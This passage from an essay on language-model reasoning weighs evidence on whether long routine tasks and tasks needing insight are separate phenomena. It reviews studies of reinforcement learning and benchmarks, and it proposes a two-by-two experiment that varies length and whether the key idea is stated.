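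Each compositional or transformative test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 15 points is three to eight problems. Some transformative problems can also be solved without the new method. In one, the solver must count the paths from the bottom left to the top right of a 10×10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall fills the third column except for its top square. Every path must cross at the top, so the only choice is where to step from the first column to the second, and there are ten paths. A solver who misses this can still work across the grid, writing in each square the number of ways to reach it. That takes fewer than 100 additions, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in the addition.

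Slips do not explain all the failures on bigger problems either. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on ordinary matrix ranks, where the method is known and only the size changes. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning to under 40%, and guesses about the answer took up more. The calculations it did became more accurate. The model seems to have been able to use the method but guessed instead of calculating, much as models wrote less reasoning when the Tower of Hanoi had too many disks.

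### Teaching a method that a model never finds

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a follow-up on programming, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Before training, it could solve almost none of the harder variants. After practice on basic versions, it solved 50–75% of slightly harder ones, 15–50% of medium ones and less than 10% of the hardest. Unlike in *OMEGA*, the model was good at combining skills. After practising simulations with moving boxes and with gravity separately, it could simulate both at once 60–70% of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can include one module for each.

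Success stayed near zero on transformative cases, which included starting positions from which a ball repeats the same path forever. An accurate enough simulator should presumably handle those positions too, so it isn't obvious that they need a new idea.

The same study shows that reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a method that a model never finds by itself. Sun and colleagues turned an old browser game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no solutions could have been in the model's training data. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts at every test problem, so rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. They therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that each program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then jumped, and the model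 ended up solving nearly all the puzzles.

Partial credit gave the model a signal that it was getting closer to a solution, which people lacked in Metcalfe and Wiebe's insight puzzles. But on a harder family of puzzles, the model learned to pass only a few more test cases and never produced a complete solution. Practice on an easier family helped only if its puzzles were related to the target puzzles. Practice on matching patterns prepared the model for them, while practice on an equally difficult set about comparing numbers did not.

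### One phenomenon or two

Better per-step accuracy should help with both long tasks and hard ones. Finding an idea usually involves some routine work, because a solver has to follow a promising idea far enough to see that it succeeds. If that takes 50 steps, a solver with 98% accuracy per step finishes without a mistake 36% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy does so 61% of the time. The more accurate solver would appear to have more insight, although both thought of the same ideas.

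One can also treat an insight step as an ordinary step with a low chance of success. A single step with an 82% chance lowers the odds of finishing a task about as much as 200 steps at 99.9% do. On this view, long tasks and hard tasks differ only in how the risk of failure is spread across steps, and training raises steps from a low chance of success to a high one. Transfer does seem to fade in a similar way in both cases. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) reports that gains shrink as test problems get further from the training problems, including on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 32 attempts.

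The best argument for treating long tasks and hard tasks as separate phenomena is that they need different remedies. Voting, shorter contexts and dividing the work into checked pieces help with long routine tasks, but voting makes results worse when the right answer is rare. A hint can help a model that lacks an idea, but not one that had the plan and slipped while carrying it out. Training methods differ in a similar way. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that also rewards novelty. On 100 hard olympiad problems, the novelty version solved 16 that the ordinary one did not, and tended to solve them by changing course partway. The ordinary version often spent its longer reasoning on failed attempts, though it also solved some problems that the novelty version missed.

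A study of planning found two abilities by statistical means. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. Some questions were local, such as which actions are possible now and what each would change. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any series of actions could ever lead to a certain state. A model with two abilities fitted the results better than a model with one, and it worked best when the chance of a correct answer was the product of two separate chances:

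P(correct) = P(local reasoning succeeds) × P(global reasoning succeeds)

This has the same form as q × pⁿ, the chance of finding an idea and then carrying out the routine work. A strong score on one ability can't make up for a weak score on the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the local ability but hardly changed the global one. The global ability isn't quite insight, though, since an exhaustive search could also answer those questions.

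The fall on patterned matrices is difficult to explain with a single ability, because practice that raised one general skill should not have raised accuracy by 56 points on one kind of problem and lowered it by 30 on another. A defender of the single scale could correctly reply that choosing a method is one more step, and that practice made this step less accurate. But that would still mean that the ability to carry out steps and the ability to choose between methods can change in opposite directions, which is most of what critics of the single scale argue. On present evidence, per-step errors cause failures on both long tasks and hard tasks, but practice on one is a poor substitute for practice on the other.

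### An experiment that would decide

The direct test is a two-by-two experiment that varies length and insight independently. No published study appears to have done this, though several from 2026 cross length with another factor.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating long tasks from hard ones. It distinguishes two properties of command-line tasks. *Work* is the number of operations a task needs, and *depth* is the number of times the agent must read a result before it can decide what to do next. A task with a hundred independent commands can have little depth, because the agent can finish it in a single turn by writing one script. The researchers told agents how many turns they had and estimated depth as the smallest limit at which one succeeded. Of the computer-generated tasks that their test model could solve, 94% needed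 no more than three turns. Depth predicted difficulty even after they accounted for work, and tasks with a lot of both were much harder. But in a deep task the agent lacks information that it can get by looking, such as an unexpected error message, whereas a task that needs insight requires an idea that the agent can't look up.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, found that longer texts made questions much harder when the evidence was scattered, but not when it was all in one place. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained models on short logical proofs and tested them on longer ones, using families of statements that differed in variety and in proof length. Models that wrote out a proof did better on the varied families than models that answered directly, but up to 50 points worse on the family with the longest proofs. A fixed search procedure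 generated all the proofs, so none depended on an original idea. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares longer chains of operations with unfamiliar settings, but the underlying calculation stays the same when the setting changes.

To vary whether a task needs insight, researchers would need several hundred new puzzles, each depending on a different idea, because a model that learns an idea in training can apply it as a routine step in the test. Each puzzle would have a short version, with perhaps five routine steps after the idea, and a long version with 100. The researchers could remove the need for insight by stating the idea in the prompt. They could then test each puzzle in four conditions, short or long and with or without the idea stated.

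Even before any training, the results would show whether length and insight interact. Suppose a model that is given the idea solves 90% of short puzzles and 45% of long ones, and a model that isn't given it solves 40% of short puzzles. If finding the idea and carrying it out are independent, length should halve the success rate in both cases, so the model should solve 20% of long puzzles without being given the idea. A much lower figure would mean that length also makes ideas harder to find, perhaps because a long problem is more distracting.

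The researchers would then train a separate copy of the model on each condition and test every copy on all four, using puzzles with unfamiliar ideas. The copy trained on short puzzles with the idea stated would show how much training of any kind helps. The table gives the predictions for two of the other copies.

| Training | If there is one phenomenon | If there are two |
|---|---|---|
| Long puzzles, idea stated | The model also solves more short puzzles without the idea | The model only gets better at carrying ideas out |
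| Short puzzles, idea not stated | The model also solves more long puzzles with the idea | The model only gets better at finding ideas |

The puzzles would have to be hard enough that the model usually misses the idea but sometimes finds it, or training without the idea would have nothing to reward. The experiment needs four training runs, which is a manageable amount of computing. One *OMEGA* run took 32 chips about 12 hours.

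If the second column is right, supervisors could train models for long routine work by labelling short stretches of it, but that training would not help the models find ideas. To train models to find ideas, supervisors would need problems whose answers they can check and a way to reward attempts that come close.
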